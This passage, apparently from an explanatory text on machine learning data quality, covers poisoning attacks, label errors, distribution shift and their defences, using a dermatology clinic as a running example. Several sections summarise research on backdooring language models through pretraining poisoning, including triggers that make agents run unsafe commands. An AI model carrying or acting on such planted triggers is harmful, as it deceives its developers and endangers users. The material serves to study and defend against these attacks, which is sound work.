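Suppose 50 of the clinic's 50,000 photographs, or 0.1 per cent, have wrong pseudo-labels. If the errors are random, a lesion with 40 close neighbours has about a 4 per cent chance of having even one mislabelled neighbour, and the correctly labelled ones outnumber it. Now suppose the error rate is the same, but all 50 mislabelled photographs resemble one particular lesion and share the same wrong label. They outnumber its 40 genuine neighbours, so a student that gives similar photographs the same label will probably get this lesion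 wrong.

### Three goals and a borderline case

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, separates attacks by their goal.

| Goal | At the clinic | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | The classifier becomes unreliable on all lesions | Falls |
| Targeted mistake | It calls one particular patient's melanoma benign | Hardly changes |
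| Hidden trigger, or backdoor | It calls any lesion beside a blue pen mark benign | Hardly changes |

General damage is the only kind that a routine accuracy check reveals, and it is also the kind that depends most predictably on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict text. They corrupted a share ε of the text and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text than a matching model trained without corruption. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was roughly C · ε^a, where C and a varied with model size and training length.

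The measured exponents were not whole numbers, whereas a smooth theory would give a = 2. In that theory, poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues obtain fractional exponents in a linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Capping the influence of these examples limits the poison's effect but also discards information, and the best cap depends on ε. For one moderate frequency of extremes, their formulas give a = 1.5 when data are ample, so a tenth of the poison does about a thirtieth of the damage. When the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, a falls to 0.67, and a tenth of the poison does more than a fifth of the damage. They present the link to real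 language models as a hypothesis.

Web pages written to influence models are a borderline case. Someone who praises a car brand in comment sections to sway human readers is not poisoning a model, even if a model later learns from the comments. If the same person writes the comments for the programs that collect training text, the definition of poisoning applies. Taken literally, it also applies to a manufacturer that formats an accurate manual for models to read. A workable test must also require that the model's developers would reject the text if they knew why it was there. The text alone may not reveal whom it was written for or whether the developers would reject it.

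In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this text would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. In a simulation that posted nothing on real sites, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with those comments passed the language and quality filters. Multiplied together, these three rates give 0.13 per cent of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. This estimate may be too high because they assumed that every site with comments would accept the attacker's. No text in automated advertisements got through, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

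### Wrong labels that the learner supplies

Nobody inspects unlabelled data closely, and the attacker does not even have to get a wrong label past anyone, because the learner attaches it.

Semi-supervised learning works by spreading labels from an image to others like it, and Carlini's attack exploits this process. The attacker inserts a few images that fill the gap between two classes, so a pseudo-label can spread from one class to a chosen image in the other. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded when the attacker controlled 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of the unlabelled images. MixMatch and UDA belong to the same family of methods as FixMatch, and STL-10 is a set of 100,000 unlabelled and 1,000 labelled photographs.

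| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | House numbers, 0.1% | House numbers, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not tested | not tested |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, 67 per cent of attempts succeeded when 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and 91 per cent succeeded at 0.5 per cent, while accuracy on other images stayed the same. Earlier attacks on fully labelled data that had the same goal and used only correctly labelled images needed to poison about 1 per cent of the training set. Eight attempts per cell are too few to compare individual cells, but Carlini also trained 1,600 FixMatch models on a shorter schedule. The attack worked on 51 per cent of them, and its success rate ranged from 25 to 85 per cent depending on the wrong label the attacker wanted. Some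 images were much harder to attack than others, and why is still unexplained.

More accurate methods were easier to poison. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks on the three methods in the table succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, but attacks on four older methods with about 60 per cent accuracy rarely succeeded. Training the newer methods less thoroughly made them less accurate and harder to poison. This is probably because methods that learn more from unlabelled images also learn more from the poisoned ones. When the number of trusted labels rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight, but those on FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

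These attacks assumed that the attacker knew at least one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, only about half succeeded, even when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the unlabelled data. The rest still made the classifier mislabel the chosen image, but not with the label the attacker wanted.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in a small digit classifier. They found that adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the trigger raised the trigger's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

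Existing defences were poorly suited to the problem. Retraining on clean data requires a large clean set, which a semi-supervised learner lacks by definition. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, protects against only a handful of insertions. Carlini therefore tested two ways of finding the inserted images.

The first defense groups images by pixel similarity and removes the largest group. This stopped the basic attack, but it works only if the inserted images look alike by the measure the defender chose.

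The second inspects training dynamics. After each pass through the data, the program records how the prediction for every unlabelled image has changed. If one image influences another, a change in the prediction for the first should precede a similar change for the second. The program measures the distance between each image's changes and those of other images one pass earlier, then averages the five smallest distances. Ordinary images are influenced by many others at once, so their average distance was about 0.02. Every inserted image had an average distance below 0.0002 because it was influenced mainly by other inserted images.

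This separated the two groups perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the method still found every inserted image but also flagged 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones. The genuine images hardest to tell from the inserted ones were near-duplicates, which can be removed with little harm. The defence doubles the training time, because the network must train again without the flagged images, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it.

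### Poisoning a model while it adapts

A model that adapts in use learns from whatever its users submit, so an attacker needs no access to its original training data. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) identified one route of attack through batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each signal. Suppose a layer's signal for a lesion is 2 in a batch that averages 1, so subtracting the average leaves +1. If an attacker's images raise the average to 3, the same lesion gets −1, and its label may change even though the photograph is unaltered. An attacker can also influence the model's parameter updates, whose effects last beyond the batch.

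That study assumed that the attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see other users' images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumed a weaker attacker, who can only submit inputs and prepares them on a stand-in model.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, thought that such work had overstated the danger. They objected that the first study gave the attacker too much access and that the second poisoned the model before adaptation began. In their own setup, the attacker knows the starting model but not its later parameters, sees only the model's responses to the attacker's own inputs, and supplies only part of the stream during adaptation. Under these limits, versions of the two earlier attacks raised the average error of seven adaptation methods on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 18.3 per cent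 to only 20.1 and 21.7 per cent. Two new attacks designed for these limits raised it to about 36 per cent.

The methods differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives the error in per cent for some methods, with the worst result from seven attacks.

| Method | Main safeguard | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Parameters never change | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Tent | None | 19.7 | 73.9 |
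| EATA | Ignores uncertain images | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| SAR | Ignores uncertain images, resists sharp changes | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | Slow averaging, altered copies of images | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| ROID | Slow averaging | 16.4 | 19.1 |

Tent failed under attack, while CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all the benefit of adapting. On damaged ImageNet photographs, however, the attacked Tent still had a lower error than the unadapted model (78.0 against 82.1 per cent), so the harm also depends on how much adaptation had helped in the first place.

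Su and colleagues then added safeguards one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. One of their two attacks uses images that leave the model uncertain, and the other uses images that the model confidently mislabels.

| Safeguards in place | Error, uncertain images | Error, confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy threshold | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Threshold and altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
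| Threshold, altered copies and slow averaging | 19.8% | 20.2% |

A confidence threshold removes many uncertain images but keeps those that the model labels wrongly with high confidence. Requiring the same prediction for altered copies of an image helps with both kinds, probably because the alterations disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen changes.

Those attacks aimed to raise the overall error. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a hidden trigger under similar limits on access. Inputs with the attacker's mark received the attacker's chosen label about 90 per cent of the time, while the model's other predictions stayed close to normal. This makes the attack hard to notice, because a service without true labels can monitor little except how often the model predicts each class. Earlier targeted attacks distorted those proportions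 by pushing many similar inputs into one class. Nguyen and Nguyen report that their attack also withstood existing defences. It requires the attacker's inputs and the marked ones to share a batch. A service could prevent this by adapting a separate copy of the model for each customer, but each copy would then have less data.

### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Earlier studies of pretraining implied that they are, because they expressed an attacker's power as a percentage of the text, and 0.1 per cent of a huge collection is more than most attackers could write. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.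 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so a 22-fold difference in share had little effect. The number of altered examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training on selected examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

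Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor that triggers it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that triggered a different behaviour.

Two follow-up studies tested whether the effects of poisoning survive further training, and their results conflict on the role of model size. Graf and colleagues used 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text to plant a preference for one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the rate at which the model favoured the chosen company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After clean fine-tuning, the rate fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent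 of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an unsafe action in agents that run commands on a computer by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. They kept all later training clean. They then tried each request 32 times. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the action appeared at least once for 13.1 per cent of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the rate also rose with model size, but only to 10.5 per cent. Requests without a trigger almost never produced the action, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

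The measure makes the attack look more effective than it is, since a rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts could mean an average success rate of only 8 per cent per attempt. But this does not explain why the rate rises with size. Fine-tuning may overwrite a mild preference between two companies more easily than a fixed response to a trigger that never appears in the clean examples. The two studies also used different texts and different later training, so comparing them does not isolate the reason.

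Some purposes require more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 in their main experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the action for 1.4 per cent of requests with the rare trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found that the clean data also matter in fine-tuning. They told a language model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the model without that instruction, the copy answered in German for 72.0 per cent of prompts containing the name and for no others. When they kept the total at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest with 30 per cent of the lists from the model told to answer in German, and it disappeared when all the lists came from that model.

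Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so either could be what predicts German. Suppose the task is a feature of strength 3 and the name a feature of strength 1, and their weighted sum must equal 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.3 and 0.1, so the task accounts for 0.9 of the sum and the name for 0.1. On an unrelated question, only the name is present, so the sum is 0.1. Adding clean lists, which contain the task without German, pushes the task's weight to 0 and the name's to 1. A developer who tested the suspicious lists by training on them alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

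### What each defence assumes

No defence works against every attacker, because each depends on something the attacker cannot or does not do.

| Defence | Assumption about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Inspecting training dynamics | The inserted examples mainly influence one another |
| Robust batch statistics | The attacker supplies less than half of each batch and works through its statistics |
| Separate models with a certified vote | The attacker inserts no more than a known number of examples |
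| Control of data origin | The attacker cannot publish through the sources that the developer trusts |

Carlini's method inspects training dynamics, so it needs a record of the model's predictions on each example over many passes. Language model pretraining often uses each document only once, so the method does not carry over directly.

Robust batch statistics replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median. If eight images in a batch have a signal of 1 and an attacker's two images have a signal of 21, the average is 5 but the median is still 1. This protects the other images in the batch from a distorted average, but it does not protect the model from harmful parameter updates.

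A certified vote guarantees mathematically that a limited number of inserted photographs cannot change a result. The clinic could divide its 50,000 photographs into 250 parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the photograph itself, and train a separate classifier on each part plus the doctors' trusted labels. An inserted photograph then enters only one part and can change at most one vote. If a lesion gets 180 votes for malignant and 70 for benign, each changed vote narrows the lead of 110 by two, so 54 inserted photographs cannot reverse the result, whatever they show. The stranger's 60 retouched photographs would exceed that limit. The drawback is that each classifier learns from only 200 unlabelled photographs. For the same guarantee against 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, a developer would need at least 501 language models that all agreed.

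Controlling where data comes from avoids the need to recognise poisoned examples. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. But even a trusted source may be open to editing. Souly and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

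If 25,000 poisoned documents enter a collection and 250 are enough for the attack to work, a filter that looks for poisoned documents must remove more than 99 per cent of them. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This works wherever the poison came from, as long as the harmful command is recognisable. The clinic has no equivalent check, because an incorrect "benign" result looks the same as a correct one.

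## Finding the cause and choosing the defence

Suppose the clinic has a trusted set of 400 checked photographs, half benign and half malignant. The classifier trained on the doctors' 500 labels gets 24 of them wrong, or 6 per cent. The classifier also trained on the 50,000 unlabelled photographs gets 40 wrong, or 10 per cent, so learning has derailed. The clinic can use the first classifier while it investigates, but it must find the cause before it can safely use the extra photographs. Any of the four causes could produce this error rate.

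| Cause | What happened | The 40 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Hurried staff left the form on "benign" for many malignant lesions | Malignant lesions called benign |
| Ambiguous inputs | A fifth of the lesions are borderline, and the pseudo-labels turned split opinions into certain ones | Half of the 80 borderline lesions, in both directions |
| Distribution mismatch | Phone cameras made every lesion look darker | Benign lesions called malignant |
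| Manipulation | A stranger's 60 photographs taught the classifier that a blue pen mark means benign, and doctors draw such marks beside lesions they plan to remove | Malignant lesions called benign |

The direction of the errors narrows the list of possible causes, but it can't separate careless labels from the pen mark, because either would make the classifier call 40 malignant lesions benign.

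### Tests that separate the causes

The easiest test is to sort the 40 errors by camera, date, body part and anything else in the clinic's records. A second trusted set, made up of close-ups, also helps. If the classifier does well on close-ups and badly on phone pictures, mismatch is more likely than careless labelling, which would affect both. But planted photographs could give the same result if they all came from phones. Problems with small groups are hard to detect in either set. If 2 per cent of malignant lesions are melanomas under a nail, the 400 photographs include only about four. Neither set will reveal a mistake shared by the doctors who checked it.

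Relabelling a random sample several times separates ambiguity from the other causes. Several doctors label each photograph independently, without seeing the recorded label, and may answer "neither". If the lesion is borderline, they disagree with one another. If the recorded label is wrong, they agree on a different one. If the photograph shows something outside the two classes, such as an insect bite, they answer "neither".

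The clinic should count the results for the doctors' original labels and the pseudo-labels separately. Errors in the original labels point to careless recording, while errors only in the pseudo-labels could come from mismatch, manipulation or the model's own confirmation bias. A random sample of 300 has a 70 per cent chance of containing none of the 60 planted photographs.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how much this sorting matters. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, divided into 16 categories. Seven annotators spent about two years checking every label and found errors in 10.5 per cent, close to the clinic's rate. But only 3.84 per cent of the documents had a wrong label that the annotators could replace with a right one. Another 5.17 per cent fitted no category, and 1.49 per cent fitted several. Perfect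 relabelling within the 16 categories would therefore have left about half the errors in place. These rates depend on category definitions that Larson and Leach wrote themselves, since the original release had none.

Retraining on random subsets can help show whether the harm is spread through the data or concentrated in a few photographs. Suppose the clinic trains several classifiers, each on the 500 labels and a different 5,000 of the unlabelled photographs. Careless labels and darker phone pictures affect every subset, so this test can't tell them apart. Borderline lesions tend to get different labels from different classifiers, but so do lesions that are merely hard. Each subset contains about six planted photographs, which may be too few for the attack to work, so the errors on marked lesions may disappear, but that would not prove manipulation. Clarke and colleagues found that some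 hidden triggers need clean data as well as planted examples, and a small subset has less of each. A clearer test is to leave out one source at a time, such as public uploads, and replace it with the same number of photographs from elsewhere.

The clinic can check for mismatch directly by training a second classifier to tell labelled photographs from unlabelled ones. If this classifier does no better than chance, the two sets probably look alike. A better score means that they differ, though perhaps only by a harmless date stamp. The test can't detect that a partner hospital follows a different guideline, because its photographs look the same. Planting 60 photographs among 50,000 would also hardly change the result.

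If the clinic suspects a particular feature, it can remove that feature from the test photographs and see whether accuracy changes. Larson and Leach did this with the identification codes that lawyers' offices had stamped on 92 per cent of the documents. A classifier that used only features of the codes was right 69 per cent of the time. When they erased the codes, the accuracy of Donut, a published document model, fell from 95.2 to 84.2 per cent. Most models that had never trained on the collection became slightly more accurate, so the codes were a shortcut specific to the training data. This shortcut was accidental, but a planted one would look the same in this test. To tell them apart, the clinic would have to find out where the photographs came from.

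### What automated detectors find and miss

Rereading photographs is slow, so the clinic might prefer software that ranks suspicious records. But *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) notes that such tools typically identify possible errors, not their causes.

One family of tools estimates how training on example i affected example j. TracIn, a common method, adds up the following over the training passes:

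I(i → j) = Σ_t (η_t/B) · (g_i · g_j).

Here η_t is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in a batch, and g_i and g_j are the two examples' loss gradients at pass t. A negative value means training on i increased the loss on j. For each error in the trusted set, the clinic can look for the training photographs with the most negative values.

Self-influence, I(i → i), needs no trusted examples. It adds up squared gradient lengths, so it is large for examples the network fits badly. If we count only the last layer and assume features of equal size, an example whose recorded label gets a probability of 0.1 contributes 81 times as much per pass as one whose label gets 0.9. A borderline lesion with the minority label, at 0.4, contributes 36 times as much as the example at 0.9. A high score can therefore come from a wrong label or a defensible one.

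Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, compared self-influence with three other signals on three image and three tabular data sets, after altering a tenth of the training examples. Self-influence was best at finding uniform label errors, but it did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class. None of the signals reliably found unusual inputs. In one test, the researchers added pictures of one kind of clothing to a set of handwritten digits and gave them all the same digit label. The network learned to put every such picture in that class, and the signals could not separate them from genuine digits, probably because a group with a consistent label is easy to fit and its gradients soon become small.

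Planted photographs that look alike and share a label could escape detection in the same way, although Myrtakis and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks. Measuring self-influence early in training may help. On one tabular data set, self-influence from the first training pass found all the examples of an artificially rare class, while the total over all passes found almost none.

*Detecting Mislabeled and Corrupted Data via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Yang and Weng, 2025) scores examples without a trained classifier. The score, ln[p(y|x)/p(y)], is high when an example's label is more common among similar inputs than in the data as a whole. It is estimated from nearest neighbours after the images are compressed. On handwritten digits, the average score fell from 1.22 to 0.53 as the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Training a simple classifier on the highest-scoring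 images improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent over training on a random selection. Mild rotation and visual noise had little effect on the score, but badly distorted digits also scored low, so a low score may indicate a wrong label or an unreadable image.

A mistake that everyone makes gets a high score. Suppose half of all lesions are labelled "benign", including every melanoma under a nail. Those wrong labels score ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. A correct "benign" label scores only 0.59 if 90 per cent of similar lesions have it, so the filter would discard the correct label first.

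Larson and Leach found the same weakness with real errors when they tested confident learning, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predicted probabilities. It found only 10.5 to 22.8 per cent of the wrong labels in the RVL-CDIP test set. Many errors followed patterns that the models had learned, such as labelling memos as letters.

### Monitoring without labels

A model that adapts in use can fail between checks. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for this case. It goes off when the model's average error rate since deployment exceeds its original error rate on labelled source data by more than a set margin, usually 5 percentage points in their tests. The incoming inputs have no labels, so the method works from the model's uncertainty. For ordinary error rates, the calculation is roughly

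error rate ≥ U − F,

where U is the share of incoming inputs about which the model is uncertain, and F is the share of source inputs about which it was uncertain but right. If the clinic's classifier is uncertain about 22 per cent of phone pictures and F was 4 per cent, the error rate is at least 18 per cent, before an allowance for sampling error. Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the program resets the cut-off for "uncertain" after each update, using 1,000 labelled source examples.

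If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20 per cent with the settings that Schirmer and colleagues used. They tested the alarm on Tent and three other adaptation methods. Under severe image noise, it went off within 25 steps for all four. It stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite photographs where the error rate rose but stayed within the margin. It also detected a collapse that they caused by giving Tent a very high learning rate.

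The alarm failed for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, even under severe noise. For these methods, an input's distance from the nearest class centre worked better than uncertainty. The alarm also comes later than one based on true labels would. Its guarantee requires that "uncertain but right" cases not become much more common than they were on the source data, unless "certain but wrong" cases offset the increase. Engineers can check this condition only with labels.

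Confident errors don't raise U, so the pen mark might never trigger the alarm. The doctors' mistake about nails wouldn't trigger it either, because it counts as correct under the source labels.

### Where the defences conflict

Once the clinic knows the cause, it can choose a defence, but the wrong choice may add to the damage.

| Cause | Premise broken | Typical symptom | Test that reveals it | Defence that fits | Defence that makes it worse |
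|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Wrong pseudo-labels are a minority in every class | Test errors resemble errors in the original records | Relabelling: doctors agree with one another but not with the record | Corrected records, or low-loss selection if noise is bounded and classes are balanced | Soft labels made from the same records |
| Ambiguous inputs | Every input has one correct label | Errors in both directions on similar lesions | Relabelling: doctors disagree with one another | Soft labels and referral | Low-loss selection |
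| Distribution mismatch | Wrong pseudo-labels are a minority in every class, and every input has a label on the list | Few errors on close-ups, many on phone pictures | Trusted sets from both populations | Some target labels, small steps or corrected class proportions | Outlier rejection, if the classes are the same |
| Manipulation | Wrong pseudo-labels have enough correct neighbours to outvote them | Failure on one narrow group | Leaving out one source at a time | Control of data origin, or a vote of separately trained models | Confidence thresholds |

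Low-loss selection can remove correct labels as well as wrong ones, and whether it helps can depend on how many labels are wrong. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods on seven medical data sets. When they changed 20 per cent of the labels on the skin lesions of DermaMNIST, in a way that depended on the image, ordinary training ended at 80.0 per cent accuracy and co-teaching, which selects low-loss examples, at 73.1. Early in training, co-teaching had discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, because their losses were higher than those of most wrong labels. The network then recognised no test images from those classes. With half the labels changed, co-teaching did better than ordinary training, ending at 65.7 per cent against 55.4.

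Borderline lesions face the same risk. If a fifth of the clinic's lesions are borderline, opinions on each are split 60 to 40, and each gets only one label, then 8 per cent of all labels express the minority view. A filter that drops the 10 per cent of examples with the highest loss could remove nearly all of these, and the remaining labels would look unanimous. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns of the same confusion with EL2N, a measure of how hard an example is to learn.

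Tracking a network's predictions throughout training gives more information than a single loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that predictions mostly continued to differ from wrong labels throughout training, whereas their agreement with hard but correct labels varied. A minority label on a borderline lesion would probably still look wrong, since the network would keep predicting the majority label.

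A confidence threshold excludes most borderline lesions but lets through confident mistakes, including many of those on darker phone pictures and probably most of the planted photographs. It also removes genuine photographs with low-confidence predictions, including neighbours that might have outvoted the planted ones.

As a model adapts, a confidence threshold such as 0.95 can also stop filtering out the same share of errors. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that Tent roughly tripled the gap between confidence and accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The paper instead measures confidence by altering the style of an image's internal features 20 times and counting how often the prediction stays the same, with a correction for collapsing models. With this measure, the gap was on average 13 percentage points smaller than with earlier methods. The measure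 gives a better estimate of whether a prediction is right, but it doesn't identify the cause of an error.

Soft labels preserve careless errors as well as split opinions. Suppose staff recorded 40 per cent of a group of similar malignant lesions as "benign". A majority label would remove the errors, while soft labels would train the classifier to give "malignant" a probability of only 0.6. If the clinic refers every case in which neither label reaches 0.8, a doctor will check all these patients. This takes time but is much safer than a confident "benign". Soft labels with referral are therefore safer when the clinic can't tell careless errors from honest disagreement.

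Outlier rejection can discard the population that the model is meant to serve. Larson and Leach tested this with 2,915 documents that fitted none of the 16 categories and 1,002 that did fit but came from new sources. They ranked documents by a ResNet-50's confidence. A document that fitted a category ranked above one that fitted none 87 per cent of the time if it came from the original archive, but only 62 per cent of the time if it came from a new source. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A threshold that kept 95 per cent of the new-source documents that fitted a category also kept 92.5 per cent of those that fitted none. BERT, which uses only the text, did almost as well on new sources (84 per cent) as on the archive (86 per cent), presumably because the wording changed less than the appearance. Similarly, a detector trained on the clinic's close-ups might reject a phone picture of an ordinary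 mole as readily as one of an insect bite.

### When several causes occur together

In a real collection, wrong labels can look like distribution mismatch. The ResNet-50 scored 62.1 per cent on documents from new sources after training on the original RVL-CDIP labels, and 75.5 per cent after training on the corrected ones, so wrong labels caused part of the apparent mismatch. These scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same team defined the categories for the corrected labels and the new documents. Correcting the labels also didn't teach the models to recognise documents outside the categories, and all nine models in this comparison became more confident about such documents.

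The combined effect of several repairs can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Correcting the labels raised the ResNet-50's test accuracy by 3.5 points, erasing the identification codes lowered it by 0.7, and removing test pages with near-copies in the training set lowered it by 3.2. These changes sum to a loss of 0.4 points, but making all three at once produced a gain of 1.3. Much of the difference arose because test pages without near-copies had more label problems than pages with them (13.1 against 9.4 per cent), so removing the pages with near-copies lowered accuracy less once the labels were correct.

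The clinic therefore has to repeat its tests after each repair, and the order of repairs matters. It makes sense to start by setting aside sources that strangers can add to, because planted photographs could distort every later estimate. The clinic should correct the doctors' records next, since errors in them can look like a problem with phone pictures. It can then use a classifier trained on the corrected records to compare close-ups with phone pictures. It should treat the remaining split votes as real disagreement only after allowing for how often its staff make mistakes.
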